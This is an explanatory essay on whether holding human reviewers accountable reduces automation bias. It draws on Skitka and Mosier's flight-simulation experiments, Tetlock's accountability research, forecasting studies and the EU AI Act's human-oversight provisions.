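# Does Being Held Accountable Reduce Automation Bias in Human Reviewers?

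## Automation bias, accountability and how each is measured

Automation bias is the habit of relying on an automated system's output instead of examining and weighing the evidence oneself. The system may be a cockpit computer that announces faults, a program that marks suspicious areas on a medical scan, or software that recommends which benefit claims to refuse. Such systems are usually right, and people tend to accept their output with too little checking. A common remedy is to have a named reviewer approve each output and answer for that decision if a manager, auditor or court later questions it. This assumes that people check more carefully when they expect to answer for a decision. Psychologists have tested that assumption in several ways, and how well it holds up depends partly on what they measured.

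### Two errors and three explanations

In the 1990s, Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and Kathleen Mosier of NASA's Ames Research Center spent several years studying automation bias in simulated flight. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, distinguishes two errors. An omission error happens when a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not flag it, as when a pilot overlooks falling oil pressure because no warning sounded. A commission error happens when a person follows a wrong automated recommendation that the available evidence contradicts, as when a pilot shuts down an engine on the computer's advice while every gauge shows it running normally.

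By definition, an omission error happens because of the automated aid. People also miss events without automation, so researchers need to know how often people miss the same events unaided before attributing misses to the aid. Commission errors allow no such comparison, since people working without the aid receive no wrong recommendation to follow.

Researchers usually explain both errors in three ways. The first is that people save effort. Reading several instruments takes attention, while a prompt gives an answer with little work, so people come to use the prompt as a rule of thumb. The second is trust in the machine. People assume that the computer has more data or calculates better than they do, so they give its output more weight than their own reading. The third is diffusion of responsibility, in which a person treats the aid as a colleague who has taken over part of the job and makes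 less effort, as people often do in groups.

The three explanations lead to different expectations about accountability. If people are saving effort, expecting to have to justify their decisions may make the effort worthwhile. If they have handed part of the job to the machine, making them personally answerable should lead them to take it back. But people who believe the machine knows better might rely on it more when under pressure to get things right. Alberdi et al. (2009) warned that the term "over-reliance" can misdescribe why people err with computer support, and so lead to remedies that do not work. They noted that the favoured responses, training and changes of procedure, do not address every cause. Accountability may not either, because a reviewer who looked and failed to see the problem does not obviously need more motivation.

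### Accountability, responsibility and liability

Accountability is the expectation that one may have to justify one's judgments or actions to others, with possible consequences. Because it is a state of mind, it can affect a decision only if the person has it while deciding. Responsibility is the duty to do a task properly. A nurse, for example, is responsible for checking a dose even if nobody will ever ask about it. Legal liability is exposure to damages or a penalty, and the law often places it on an employer or a manufacturer. A reviewer can therefore have a duty to check but feel no accountability, because no one in the office has ever reopened an old file. Another reviewer may feel accountable despite facing no personal liability, because a supervisor goes through the mistakes at a weekly meeting.

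Laboratory experiments almost entirely study accountability, not legal liability. A typical researcher tells some participants that they will have to explain their choices afterwards, does not tell the others, and asks everyone at the end how accountable they felt, to check that the instruction worked. Participants do not risk being sued for mistakes in a simulated flight, so these experiments bear on legal liability only by analogy.

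It also matters what people expect to be held accountable for. Under process accountability, a person has to justify how they reached a decision, including which documents they opened, what they compared and why they discounted a warning. Under outcome accountability, others judge the person on how the decision turned out. These create very different incentives for someone reviewing a good automated system. If the system is right 94 times in 100, a reviewer who approves everything unread will have a good record of outcomes and, on most days, nothing to explain, but would struggle to tell a supervisor how they had checked. However, people under process accountability can learn to produce the record of a check, such as a ticked box or a stock sentence, without doing the check.

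The timing of accountability also matters. People who learn before deciding that they will have to justify the decision can still look at more evidence, while people who learn afterwards can only work on the justification. An experimenter can separate these situations, but they overlap in a job with a steady stream of items, because reviewers are questioned about earlier decisions before they make later ones.

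### The baseline experiment

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had an automated aid with people who did the same task without one. The team did not manipulate accountability until a 2000 study, but the 1999 results provide a baseline for later experiments to improve on.

In the experiment described in Skitka's NASA report, 80 undergraduates each completed eight simulated flights of 8 minutes 20 seconds. Most of their attention went to a joystick task, keeping a symbol on a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge needle entered a red zone. There were 100 of these events per session, roughly one every 40 seconds. If a participant didn't respond to a gauge, it went back to normal after ten seconds.

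Half of the participants had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them which button to press. It gave a correct prompt for 88 events, no prompt for six, and a wrong instruction for six, so about 94% of the instructions it gave were correct. The experimenters told these participants that the aid could fail in both ways, and that the gauges and the map were always accurate. Participants could therefore check the aid against reliable information on the same screen.

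Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not flag, while those without it missed 0.18. When the aid gave six wrong instructions, participants followed 3.92 of them on average. One participant followed none, and 23% followed all six. Yet over all 100 events the aided group did better, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. The table splits those totals by type of event. The last column shows the results for a hypothetical person who obeys every prompt and looks at nothing else. Some of the other entries are calculated by subtraction from Skitka's figures.

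| Correct responses to | Aided group | Unaided group | Blind obedience to the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 events with a correct prompt | 83.03 | 71.85 | 88 |
| 6 events that the aid did not flag | 3.56 | 5.82 | 0 |
| 6 events with a wrong instruction | 2.08 | about 6 | 0 |
| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 | 88 |

Participants with the aid gave about eleven more correct responses than those without it where the aid worked, and about six fewer where it failed. The aided group did worse overall if a mistake on one of the twelve failures does more than about 1.8 times the harm of an ordinary mistake. The published abstract leads with the unaided participants outperforming those who had the aid, and a reader who stopped there would not learn that the aided group gave more correct responses in total.

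The unaided group's record on the twelve failures looks almost too good, given that it responded correctly to only 82% of the other events. Scoring may explain some of this, because on the six unflagged events Skitka counted any button press, right or wrong, as noticing the event. The unaided group's figure of 0.18 missed may therefore be slightly too low, but the gap between it and the aided group's 2.44 is far too wide for that to matter much.

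The study is less decisive about the three explanations. The aided participants underestimated the aid's reliability by a wide margin, putting it at about 81% for notifications and 82% for instructions, and all of them remembered that the gauges were accurate. They were following a source they believed was wrong nearly one time in five over instruments they knew were right, which is hard to explain as simple trust in the aid. Saving effort fits better, though the aided group rated the task as just as difficult as the unaided group did and tracked the target no better, so any attention they saved did not show up in either measure.

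The questionnaire offers some support for diffusion of responsibility. Among the aided participants, those who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. Those who believed that following the aid made them more accurate also made more errors, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.59 respectively. However, only 39 people answered these questions, and they did so at the end of the session, so those who had relied on the aid may have been describing what they had just done. Skitka's treatment of suspicion is also confusing. In her table, participants who estimated that the aid gave more bad instructions made fewer errors, but in her summary, those who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest.

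Her next experiment tested diffusion of responsibility another way, by comparing 48 people working alone with 48 two-person crews. A second crew member might have caught more problems or encouraged the pilot to relax. Crews made both types of error about as often as individuals, possibly because these two effects cancelled out.

### Why less reliance is not better reliance

The results in the table do not support relying on the aid less. A participant who ignored it altogether would in effect join the unaided group, making no commission errors and almost no omission errors but getting five fewer events right.

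Partial distrust can be worse still. Suppose the blindly obedient person in the last column starts to overrule one instruction in four at random, perhaps because a supervisor has complained about rubber-stamping. Commission errors fall by a quarter, from 6 to 4.5, which would look like a success in an experiment that counted only those errors. But the person also rejects 22 of the 88 correct instructions, so correct responses drop from 88 to 67.5. The person relies on the aid less but is no better at telling when it is wrong. Better reliance means accepting the output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, and in most jobs people learn which it is by checking.

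The real participants gained almost nothing from the combination. Their average score of 88.67 was barely above the 88 they would have scored by always following the aid. They responded correctly to between five and six of the aid's twelve failures, but responded wrongly, or not at all, to about five of the events for which the aid had given a correct prompt. Skitka did not record how many of those five were deliberate overrides and how many were slips or late button presses, so it is unclear whether the participants distrusted the aid in the wrong places or were just busy with the joystick.

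A test of accountability therefore needs at least four separate counts, each as a share of the occasions when the behaviour was possible. Commission errors are the wrong recommendations that people followed, out of all the wrong ones they received. The rate in this study was 65%. Omission errors are the unflagged problems that people missed, out of all unflagged problems. The rate was 41% with the aid and 3% without it. Wrong rejections are the correct outputs that people overruled. The study gives only an upper limit for these, about 6%, which is the share of correctly prompted events that went wrong for any reason. Verification is observable checking of an output against other evidence before acting on it. The study has no figure for this, because the gauges were always on the screen and nothing recorded whether participants looked at them.

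Commission errors can arise in at least two ways. Skitka distinguished people who never look for the contradicting evidence from people who notice it but discount it in favour of the automated aid. Both groups make the same observable error. Accountability might well change how often people look for the evidence, but those who see it and still believe the aid need a different intervention.

The experiment with the two-person crews also shows that an instruction to check can have little effect. Some participants learned in training that they could verify the aid's directives, and others learned that they must. Half of all participants also saw the word "Verify" beside every directive, which made no difference. Participants told that they must verify made an average of 3.31 commission errors out of six, against 3.84 for those with the ordinary training, a difference Skitka considered too small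 to count as an effect. Only a group taught about the two kinds of error and how to prevent them made clearly fewer commission errors, at 2.59, and its omission errors did not fall. Because the experiment did not record who looked at the gauges, it is impossible to tell whether the participants told to verify failed to check, or checked and were not persuaded.

A researcher who has all four counts can distinguish different effects of accountability. If accountable reviewers are really checking, verification should rise, commission and omission errors should both fall, and wrong rejections should fall or stay the same. If they are only being cautious to protect themselves, commission errors may fall while wrong rejections rise and verification barely changes. If verification rises but errors don't change, reviewers may be checking superficially, or the evidence may be too hard to interpret.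 A researcher cannot determine from these counts how much checking is worth the effort, and some researchers argue that monitoring a good aid lightly can be rational.

These distinctions will soon matter for compliance with the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make human oversight possible and to enable overseers to remain aware of a "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which it calls automation bias. The Commission's text of *Article 26* requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a test of whether those people check the output. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the focus on providers does not adequately address design and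 context as causes of the bias. Amendments in July 2026 postponed both articles without changing their wording. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. The *Article 26* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk under Annex I, which covers regulated products.

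## Experiments on accountability and human judgment

Psychologists began studying accountability in the 1970s, well before anyone proposed it as a remedy for automation bias, and most of their experiments did not involve automation. Participants judged criminal cases, job applicants or political questions, so the results show how expecting to explain a judgment affects people's thinking when they have no automated answer to rely on.

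The standard summary of this work is *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, by the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock (1999). They looked at when accountability reduces a bias, has no effect or makes the bias worse, and concluded that only a narrow range of arrangements leads people to think harder and more critically about their own judgments. Tetlock later told Julie Beck of The Atlantic that accountability almost always influences decisions, "but it's not always good".

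### The conditions for self-critical thinking

According to Lerner and Tetlock, people are most likely to examine their own reasoning if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to answer to an audience whose views they do not know. The audience should also care about accuracy, be more interested in how people reached their judgment than in any particular result, be reasonably well informed, and have a legitimate reason for asking.

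These conditions follow from Tetlock's social contingency model. *Accountable for What?* (2021), a study of decision-making in the public sector, describes the model as treating people as "intuitive politicians" who want to look good to those they answer to and anticipate their objections. People who already know what their boss wants to hear can satisfy the boss with little thought, but those who don't know have to prepare for criticism from several directions, which may improve their judgment.

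Tetlock and his colleagues distinguish three ways people cope with having to justify themselves. When people know the audience's views and have not yet committed themselves, they tend to take a position the audience will like, which Tetlock and his colleagues call the acceptability heuristic. In *Accountability and Complexity of Thought* (1983), Tetlock asked people for their thoughts and opinions on affirmative action, capital punishment and defence spending. Some expected their answers to stay anonymous, while others expected to justify them to a liberal, to a conservative, or to a person whose politics they did not know. Those who expected to face a liberal or a conservative gave opinions closer to that person's politics, but did not think about the issues in a more complex way than the anonymous group did.

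Brown (1999), in *Do the Right Thing*, simulated a meeting about an advertisement with account managers, researchers and creative staff from several advertising agencies. Accountability did not always lead participants to emphasise the most accurate information. It could also push them towards information acceptable to the groups they felt answerable to.

Tetlock's participants who did not know the other person's politics had no such shortcut. They gave more complex answers, recognising more sides of the issue and connecting them. In the model, this is called preemptive self-criticism, since people look for the weaknesses in their position before anyone else can. An experiment presented by Accountable Governance, a research project at Utrecht University, suggests that practising officials do it too. Professional regulators and students worked on a judgment task with conflicting and incomplete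 information, under varying conditions of accountability. Accountability improved the regulators' decision time and recall, and they showed no recency bias, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever came last.

People who have already taken a position put their effort into defending it, a response known in the model as defensive bolstering. Tetlock tested all three responses together with Richard Boettger and Linda Skitka, who later ran the simulated flights, in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping with Accountability* (1989). Participants again gave their views on political issues, but some set out their thoughts before stating a position and others afterwards. Those who had not committed themselves shifted their views towards those of a known audience or thought more flexibly for an unknown one, much as in 1983. Those who had already stated a position and expected to justify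 it spent most of their effort on reasons they were right.

The timing of accountability affects judgments about evidence as well as opinions. In *Accountability and the Perseverance of First Impressions* (1983), Tetlock had people read the evidence in a criminal case, with the incriminating material first for some and last for others. People who did not expect to justify their verdict gave too much weight to whatever they read first. Those told before reading that they would have to justify it did not show this effect, but those told only afterward did, presumably because they had already interpreted the later evidence in light of the earlier.

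There is no correct opinion on capital punishment, so the attitude studies show how people thought but not whether they reached a better answer. The criminal case comes closer to testing the quality of judgment, because the order of the evidence should not affect the verdict. But these participants made only a few judgments in one sitting, with no pressure to get through a long queue of cases.

Researchers have looked less closely at the remaining conditions, which concern what the audience wants and whether it has a legitimate reason to ask. If the audience rewards something other than accuracy, people will supply that instead. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, would not expect accountability to improve forecasts if, for example, forecasters answered to an audience that prized funny explanations. Legitimacy depends partly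 on tone. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, compare asking people to defend their views with asking them to "help us to understand why you see things as you do". They cite evidence that people react badly to control systems that treat them as lazy or incompetent, but say that researchers have not fully investigated how such signals affect decisions.

### More effort does not always mean better judgment

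Thinking harder prevents only some mistakes. Lerner and Tetlock found that accountability reduces biases that come from people's inattention to useful information in front of them. It does little for people who lack the knowledge a task requires, such as a rule of statistics. It can also make judgment worse if the easiest choice to justify is a poor one, or if some of the information is irrelevant.

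Tetlock and Boettger (1989) asked people to predict students' grades. Some participants received only useful facts, such as how many hours a student studied, while others also received facts with no bearing on grades. The irrelevant facts weakened the influence of the useful ones, making predictions less extreme, and this effect was stronger among people who expected to justify their predictions. Hall's (2015) review of accountability research lists other harms linked to accountability, including age stereotyping, wasted resources and flawed performance evaluations.

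These results suggest that a reviewer who conscientiously reads the whole file may reject a correct automated output because of an irrelevant detail. In the record, this error would look like diligence.

### Process and outcome accountability

Lerner and Tetlock's preference for an audience interested in process rests partly on experiments that compare process accountability with outcome accountability. In one of the best known, published in 1996, Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates asked participants to estimate other people's attitudes and give probabilities for their answers. Participants in the process condition expected an interview about how they had made their judgments, while those in the outcome condition could earn a bonus for good results. Process accountability led to better-calibrated probabilities. Probabilities are well calibrated when, for example, events people call 70% likely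 happen about 70% of the time. But participants in the process condition also considered irrelevant information more often.

Siegel-Jacobs and Yates argued that outcome accountability adds pressure without guidance, whereas under process accountability people know what to attend to and that they won't be blamed for bad luck if they use a defensible method.

Patil and colleagues, including Tetlock himself, see two problems with applying results like these to organisations. In most such experiments, an interviewer took an interest in how process-accountable participants thought, while outcome-accountable participants often received only a bonus. Some of the advantage of process accountability may therefore come from treating people as though their reasoning mattered. Experimenters also usually left process-accountable participants unsure what counted as a good process, and this uncertainty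 produces self-criticism. Organisations tend to have written procedures, and employees who know which steps their managers expect may follow them even when the steps are inadequate. Most jobs that involve reviewing automated output have such a procedure.

Whether process accountability works better than outcome accountability also depends on the task. In 2011, Bart de Langhe and colleagues found that process accountability did better on tasks where people could weigh pieces of information one by one and add them up, but not where the pieces combined in more complicated ways and people had to rely more on their memory of similar cases. Patil and colleagues describe the study as showing that outcome accountability was better on the complicated tasks, while the psychologist Janina Hoffmann and two colleagues, in a later paper, describe it as showing no difference in accuracy.

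Chang and colleagues tested both kinds of accountability over a much longer period. In a forecasting tournament that ran from August 2014 to June 2015, 1,850 people could give probabilities for up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. They could update their forecasts until each question closed. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three kinds of accountability, and to work alone or in teams.

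Outcome-accountable forecasters received scores for accuracy alone. Process-accountable forecasters received a monthly score for their method. Other trained forecasters determined half of that score by rating how useful and insightful the written explanations were. The other half was based on behaviour that had predicted accuracy in earlier years, including how often forecasters updated their forecasts, how many links they put in their explanations and how many news stories they opened. A third group received both kinds of score.

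The table shows the accuracy of each group's average forecast as a Brier score, which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible. A forecaster who always says 50% on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5.

| Group | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|
| Outcome accountability | 0.277 |
| Process and outcome accountability | 0.297 |
| Process accountability | 0.330 |
| Outcome accountability, without training | 0.269 |
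| Separately recruited: outcome accountability | 0.282 |
| Separately recruited: no accountability | 0.411 |

Forecasters held accountable for outcomes outperformed those held accountable for process, and the gap grew over time. The process-accountable forecasters wrote explanations that did more to improve other people's forecasts. However, they were more likely to leave. Among forecasters working alone, 78% of the process-accountable group stayed, compared with 86% of the outcome-accountable group.

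The largest difference in the table is between having some accountability and having none, but it is also the least reliable. Chang and colleagues say they did not randomly assign people to the no-accountability group, although elsewhere they describe random assignment within a separately recruited pool. The no-accountability group also received no training and no feedback on its forecasts. Training doesn't seem to explain the gap, because untrained forecasters with outcome accountability did as well as trained ones. Feedback might explain it, because outcome-accountable forecasters saw how accurate they had been about three times a month, and people can learn from such scores whether or not they feel answerable to anyone.

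*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022), a meta-analysis by nursing researchers at the University of Haifa, pooled nine experiments, including Chang's. It found no overall difference between outcome and process accountability. The average gap was 0.09 standard deviations in favour of outcome accountability, with a confidence interval that included zero. Outcome accountability led to better performance in the six experiments with complex tasks, by 0.48 standard deviations, while process accountability did so in the three with simple tasks, by 0.96.

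This split is plausible but not well established. Results still varied widely within each group of tasks, so complexity explains only part of the variation. The researchers could not include the Siegel-Jacobs and Yates study because it did not report the figures they needed. Their table of studies also seems to contain a copying error. It gives one 2007 experiment the same pair of sample sizes as Chang's tournament, and the sizes add up to 1,362 people, but the reported total is 1,080.

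The meta-analysis measured performance, so it cannot show whether people looked at more evidence. Some researchers at Erasmus University Rotterdam have measured people's search for information, which is closer to verification than accuracy is. An article from RSM, the university's management school, describes an experiment that used eye-tracking to record how long people looked at each piece of information and how often they moved between pieces. In that experiment, process accountability led to a more thorough search and better decisions. *Hour of Judgment*, Sluga's dissertation at the same university, compared process and outcome accountability on several kinds of task and recorded what people looked up before deciding in one of them. It leaves open whether any difference between the two is robust or depends on factors that researchers do not yet understand.

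### Studies that found little or no effect

Comparing process accountability with outcome accountability cannot show whether either is better than no accountability. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, compared process accountability with conditions that required no justification. They expected process accountability to make people rely more on working out rules and less on remembering similar cases, which would help on some tasks and hurt on others.

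In the first experiment, 144 people in Berlin learned to estimate how poisonous imaginary bugs were from their legs, antennae, wings and spots. The formula was complicated enough that remembering earlier bugs worked better than looking for a rule. Each participant made 250 estimates and learned the right answer after each one. After 20 of these estimates, chosen at random, the accountable group had to explain their judgment well enough for another person to reproduce it. They knew they would have to explain some estimates, but not which ones. A good explanation improved their chance of winning a €50 voucher. A second group sometimes had to state how much each feature had contributed to their estimate, and a third group did neither.

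All three groups learned equally well, and in a final test on new bugs the accountable group was as accurate as the others. Hoffmann and colleagues used an analysis that can measure support for there being no effect. The accuracy results were about five and a half times as likely if the conditions made no difference as if they did. Accountability also did not change whether people relied on rules or on memory. In a second experiment, on a task where working out a rule should have helped, justification did not improve accuracy either. It only made people less confident in the particular estimates they had to explain.

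This result is strong evidence against the idea that asking for reasons improves judgment by itself. The set-up also resembles a workplace spot check, because people know that someone will question 8% of their decisions but not which ones. But all the participants earned money for accuracy and got immediate feedback, so even those who did not have to justify anything had good reason to try. The person who would read the explanations had no authority over them, and a smaller chance of winning a voucher is a mild consequence. Accountability could still make a difference for people who would otherwise make little effort.

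*Accountable for What?* varied how precisely a standard defined what people were accountable for. It predicted that specific rules would make decisions more impartial and that general standards would make people put in more effort. An online experiment and a classroom experiment gave only tentative support for the effort prediction and none for the impartiality prediction.

The literature as a whole is more favourable to accountability. In *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, Aleksovska, Schillemans and Grimmelikhuijsen (2019) collected 266 experiments from 211 articles published between 1970 and 2016. They found many desirable effects on decisions and behaviour, most often that people took longer to decide. They also found negative effects, and cautioned that the results cannot always be transferred to public administration.

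The review is good evidence that accountability can change how people decide, but weaker evidence for how often it helps. Its search, which Aleksovska documents in a supplement, covered published work containing the words "accountability" and "experiment". In most fields, studies that find no effect are less likely to be published, and some experiments on justification do not use the word "accountability". Longer decision times are also ambiguous evidence about automation bias, because a person can spend the extra time checking the evidence or composing an explanation.

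### A reviewer under pressure to approve quickly

None of these experiments asked people to review automated output, so applying Lerner and Tetlock's conditions to a reviewer is an inference. Suppose a woman at an insurance company approves claim decisions drafted by a computer program. Her name goes on each decision, and an auditor or a court may ask her about any of them. Her manager displays how many claims each reviewer approves per hour and speaks to anyone who falls behind. It is not known how many of the conditions can fail before the benefit disappears.

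The reviewer has known since she took the job that she might have to explain her decisions, but she sees the program's conclusion before she has weighed the claim herself. The experiments do not show whether someone else's draft commits a person the way their own stated opinion does. Her own earlier approvals may well commit her in that way. If she has approved forty similar claims in a morning and then notices a problem that affects all of them, rejecting the next one means admitting that she got the others wrong.

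The condition that most clearly fails is that the reviewer should not know what her audience wants. Her manager wants approvals, which gives her a reason to approve. An auditor might want something different, but the manager is there every day. In 2000, Melanie Green, Penny Visser and Tetlock reported that people who had to answer to audiences with conflicting views responded with both careful compromises and low-effort evasion. The reviewer could evade the conflict by approving the claim and adding a vague note of caution. If the manager praised rejections instead, her desire to please him could lead her to reject correct outputs.

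The manager presumably wants correct decisions too, but he is measuring speed. A wrong approval may be discovered months later or never, while he sees a slow morning immediately. Chang's forecasters regularly learned how accurate they had been. Without similar feedback, the reviewer has little reason to believe her employer cares about accuracy as much as pace, and little chance to learn which claims the program gets wrong.

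Asking the reviewer to record a reason for each decision shows some interest in process, but the company may accept a stock sentence. Chang's team scored forecasters partly on links and clicks, which are easy to produce without thinking, but did not tell them exactly which actions counted. A reviewer filling in a form knows what it requires. Her reasons will also get little scrutiny if the person reading them knows the hourly figures but not the claims. An experienced claims assessor could ask why she accepted a repair bill that did not match the photographs.

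A reviewer may readily accept that claimants and courts have a right to her reasons, but she is less likely to accept the same demand from an employer that gives her too little time to read the file and then blames her for what she missed. Research on distrustful supervision suggests that she would resent the employer's demand, although it does not show how much less she would check.

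## Flight simulation experiments on accountability and automated aids

In the experiments closest to this reviewer's situation, people in a simulated cockpit work with an automated aid and expect to explain afterwards how they used it. Skitka and Mosier's group ran most of these experiments in the 1990s, first with students and later with commercial pilots as well. Students who expected questions about their accuracy or overall performance checked more and made fewer errors. Pilots given a similar warning performed about the same as pilots who were not.

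### Students who expected an interview

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 181 non-pilots fly five simulated trials with an automated aid that sometimes failed to flag an event and sometimes recommended the wrong response. They told one group that its performance would not be recorded. They told four other groups to expect an interview in which each would have to justify how well it had met a different goal: overall performance, accuracy, response speed, or tracking (keeping a symbol on a moving target).

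Participants could check the aid against information on a second monitor. The researchers used these checks as a direct measure of verification, which the 1999 baseline study lacked.

Participants who expected to justify their overall performance or their accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors than those who thought nobody was recording them. They also used the second monitor more, so they probably made fewer errors because they checked more. Participants who expected to justify their speed or their tracking did no better than those who thought they were unrecorded, and checked even less.

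The results for the speed and tracking groups matter at least as much to anyone who wants to use accountability as a remedy. All four groups expected to face an interviewer, so these two were accountable in the sense that most workplace rules require. But the questions they expected gave them a reason not to check, because looking at another monitor takes time and takes a person's eyes off a moving target. Someone who expects to be asked why they were slow does best to press whichever button the aid names. The insurance reviewer whose manager displays claims per hour is in much the same position.

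Most people in an experiment assume that the researchers are recording what they do. The unrecorded group was told otherwise and may have tried less hard than usual, which would explain part of the gap between it and the other groups. An organisation that introduces accountability may therefore gain less than the experiment suggests, because its staff usually know already that the system logs their decisions. This problem does not affect the comparison among the four interview groups, who all believed that the researchers were recording them and would ask questions.

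### Accountability or a clear goal

That comparison is also the basis of the main objection to the study. In their review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey suggested that specific goals and motivation, rather than accountability, could explain the students' improvement. The students who did better knew that accuracy or overall performance mattered and had a reason to try. If that was enough, a supervisor could get the same benefit without the interview by telling people clearly what to aim for.

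The difference among the four groups fits this objection well. If having to justify themselves had made people check more, the speed and tracking groups should also have checked more than the unrecorded group. Instead, they attended to what they expected to be asked about, as people who had simply been given those goals might have done.

The result for overall performance fits the objection less well. Overall performance is hardly a specific goal, since it covers speed and tracking as well as accuracy, yet accountability for it worked about as well as accountability for accuracy. Skitka and colleagues can explain both results with one idea, that people prepare to defend whatever they expect an interviewer to raise. The objection could still be right, but it would have to explain the overall performance group by general motivation and the accuracy group by a specific goal.

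The experiment with two-person crews also gives some evidence on what a goal does by itself, because nobody in it expected an interview. Skitka found that instructing participants to verify every directive, which is about as specific as a goal can be, made no clear difference to commission errors. However, each training group had only about 32 crews or individuals, so the instruction could have prevented one commission error per participant, or even slightly more, and the experiment might still have missed it. The result is therefore only weak evidence against the view that a clear goal is enough.

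The 2000 study cannot show whether the goal or the expected interview caused the improvement, because Skitka and colleagues compared people who had both with people who had neither. An experiment could separate the two by telling half the participants to concentrate on accuracy, giving the rest no particular goal, and telling half of each group to expect an interview. If only the goal matters, participants who have it should check equally often with or without the interview. If accountability adds something, those who expect an interview should check more.

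In practice it is hard to hold people accountable without giving them a goal, because people are always accountable for something, and telling them what they will be asked about tells them what matters. The objection therefore weakens the claim that accountability in itself improves checking, but not the narrower claim that accountability for accuracy can do so. Interviews and audits also take staff time, whereas a manager can set a goal in one sentence, so an organisation would want to know how much interviews and audits add before adopting them.

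### Failing to look or failing to believe

Based on the 2000 results, Skitka and colleagues also attributed omission errors to lapses in vigilance, and commission errors to a combination of failing to consider other information and believing that the aid's judgment is superior.

An earlier study in Skitka's report to NASA tried to separate these two causes of commission errors by removing the need to check the gauges. Seventy students read about an aircraft that suddenly handles badly and smells of smoke. A computer reports a fire in engine 1 and recommends shutting it down, while the gauges show engine 1 running normally and engine 2 failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the situation. Each version stated how often the computer and the gauges were each right, and whether the nearest airport was close or far.

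Skitka scored a choice as +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The average over all choices was 0.01, meaning students had no overall preference. When one source was more reliable, the great majority of students followed it, whichever it was. The distance to the airport made no difference. Since students who could see both sources did not favour the computer, Skitka concluded that commission errors in the simulator mostly happen because people act before checking other sources, rather than because they check and then discount what they see.

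The students were split in a way the average doesn't show. Their scores clustered around −0.33, which means following the gauges in 12 of the 18 choices, and +0.33, which means following the computer in 12. Skitka gave the students two personality questionnaires to find out who tended to follow the computer. Only closed-mindedness was related to following it, with a correlation of 0.26. The questionnaires covered so many traits that one weak correlation could easily be a coincidence.

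If Skitka's conclusion is right, getting people to look would remove most of the problem, which is encouraging for accountability. But comparing sources was far easier in the written scenarios than it is in a cockpit or an office. Students read both readings, answered questions to confirm they understood them, and knew exactly how reliable each source was. A reviewer with a real case file has to find the contradicting evidence, recognise it as contradictory, and guess how far to trust it. That difference may explain the 2000 conclusion that belief in the aid also plays a part.

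### Commercial pilots

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, tested professional pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the traditional dials. The pilots flew simulated scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed to report a problem or gave a false indication. The researchers made some pilots accountable for their performance, much as they had done with students, but this had no significant effect.

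They then regrouped the pilots by whether they reported feeling accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation. Those who did checked the automation more and made fewer errors than the others. This is a different kind of evidence from the result for the accountability instruction, because the researchers chose who received the instruction, whereas feeling accountable depended on the pilots' own characters and habits. Reports of the study often give both results together, which can leave the impression that holding pilots accountable works as long as they take it seriously.

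In one event in the scenarios, the automation reported an engine fire that did not exist and that other indications did not support. Every pilot shut the engine down, so neither imposed nor felt accountability prevented this commission error. Because all the pilots responded the same way, this event cannot explain the link between felt accountability and fewer errors, which must come from other, less dramatic events.

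Some of the pilots who shut down the engine may have noticed the conflicting indications and decided to act on the warning anyway, but the simulator recorded the same error for them as for pilots who never looked. They would have had a reason to act on the warning, because a pilot who leaves a burning engine running may lose the aircraft, whereas one who shuts down a healthy engine usually still has another.

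### Felt and imposed accountability

Feeling accountable could plausibly lead pilots to check more, but the link could have other explanations. Conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check everything, without one causing the other. Differences in training or experience could also produce the link. In this study, more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors.

The influence could also run in the opposite direction. Pilots who had checked the automation carefully would have better reason than those who had not to say they had felt accountable for how they used it. The wording of the question makes this more likely, because feeling accountable for one's strategy in using the automation is close to having had a strategy. It would not be surprising if pilots who had a strategy also checked more, and that finding would not show an employer how to get more pilots to adopt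 one.

Another problem is that the researchers made this comparison post hoc, after the planned one had found nothing. Researchers who search their results for patterns will sometimes find one that arose by chance. This pattern is sensible and agrees with the team's student data, so chance is probably not the whole explanation, but the result needs a new experiment to confirm it.

Mosier and colleagues found that the accountability instruction's effect on pilots' checking was too small to distinguish from zero. If the instruction affects checking only by making people feel more accountable, this result could mean that it raised that feeling only slightly, that the feeling has little effect on checking, or that the experiment had too few pilots to detect a modest effect. The correlation between feeling accountable and checking gives an estimate of how much the feeling affects checking, but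 conscientiousness and hindsight inflate that estimate by an unknown amount.

There is good reason to think that *a* was small for pilots. Airline pilots regularly fly simulators in front of examiners who can affect their careers, and they are responsible for the aircraft whether or not a researcher mentions an interview, so one more person asking questions would add little. Students in a university laboratory start with much less at stake, so the same instruction could make them feel much more accountable. On this explanation, accountability can work, but adding more does little for people who already feel it. That would be discouraging for many proposals on human oversight, because the reviewers in those proposals are often doctors, caseworkers and other professionals who already answer for their decisions.

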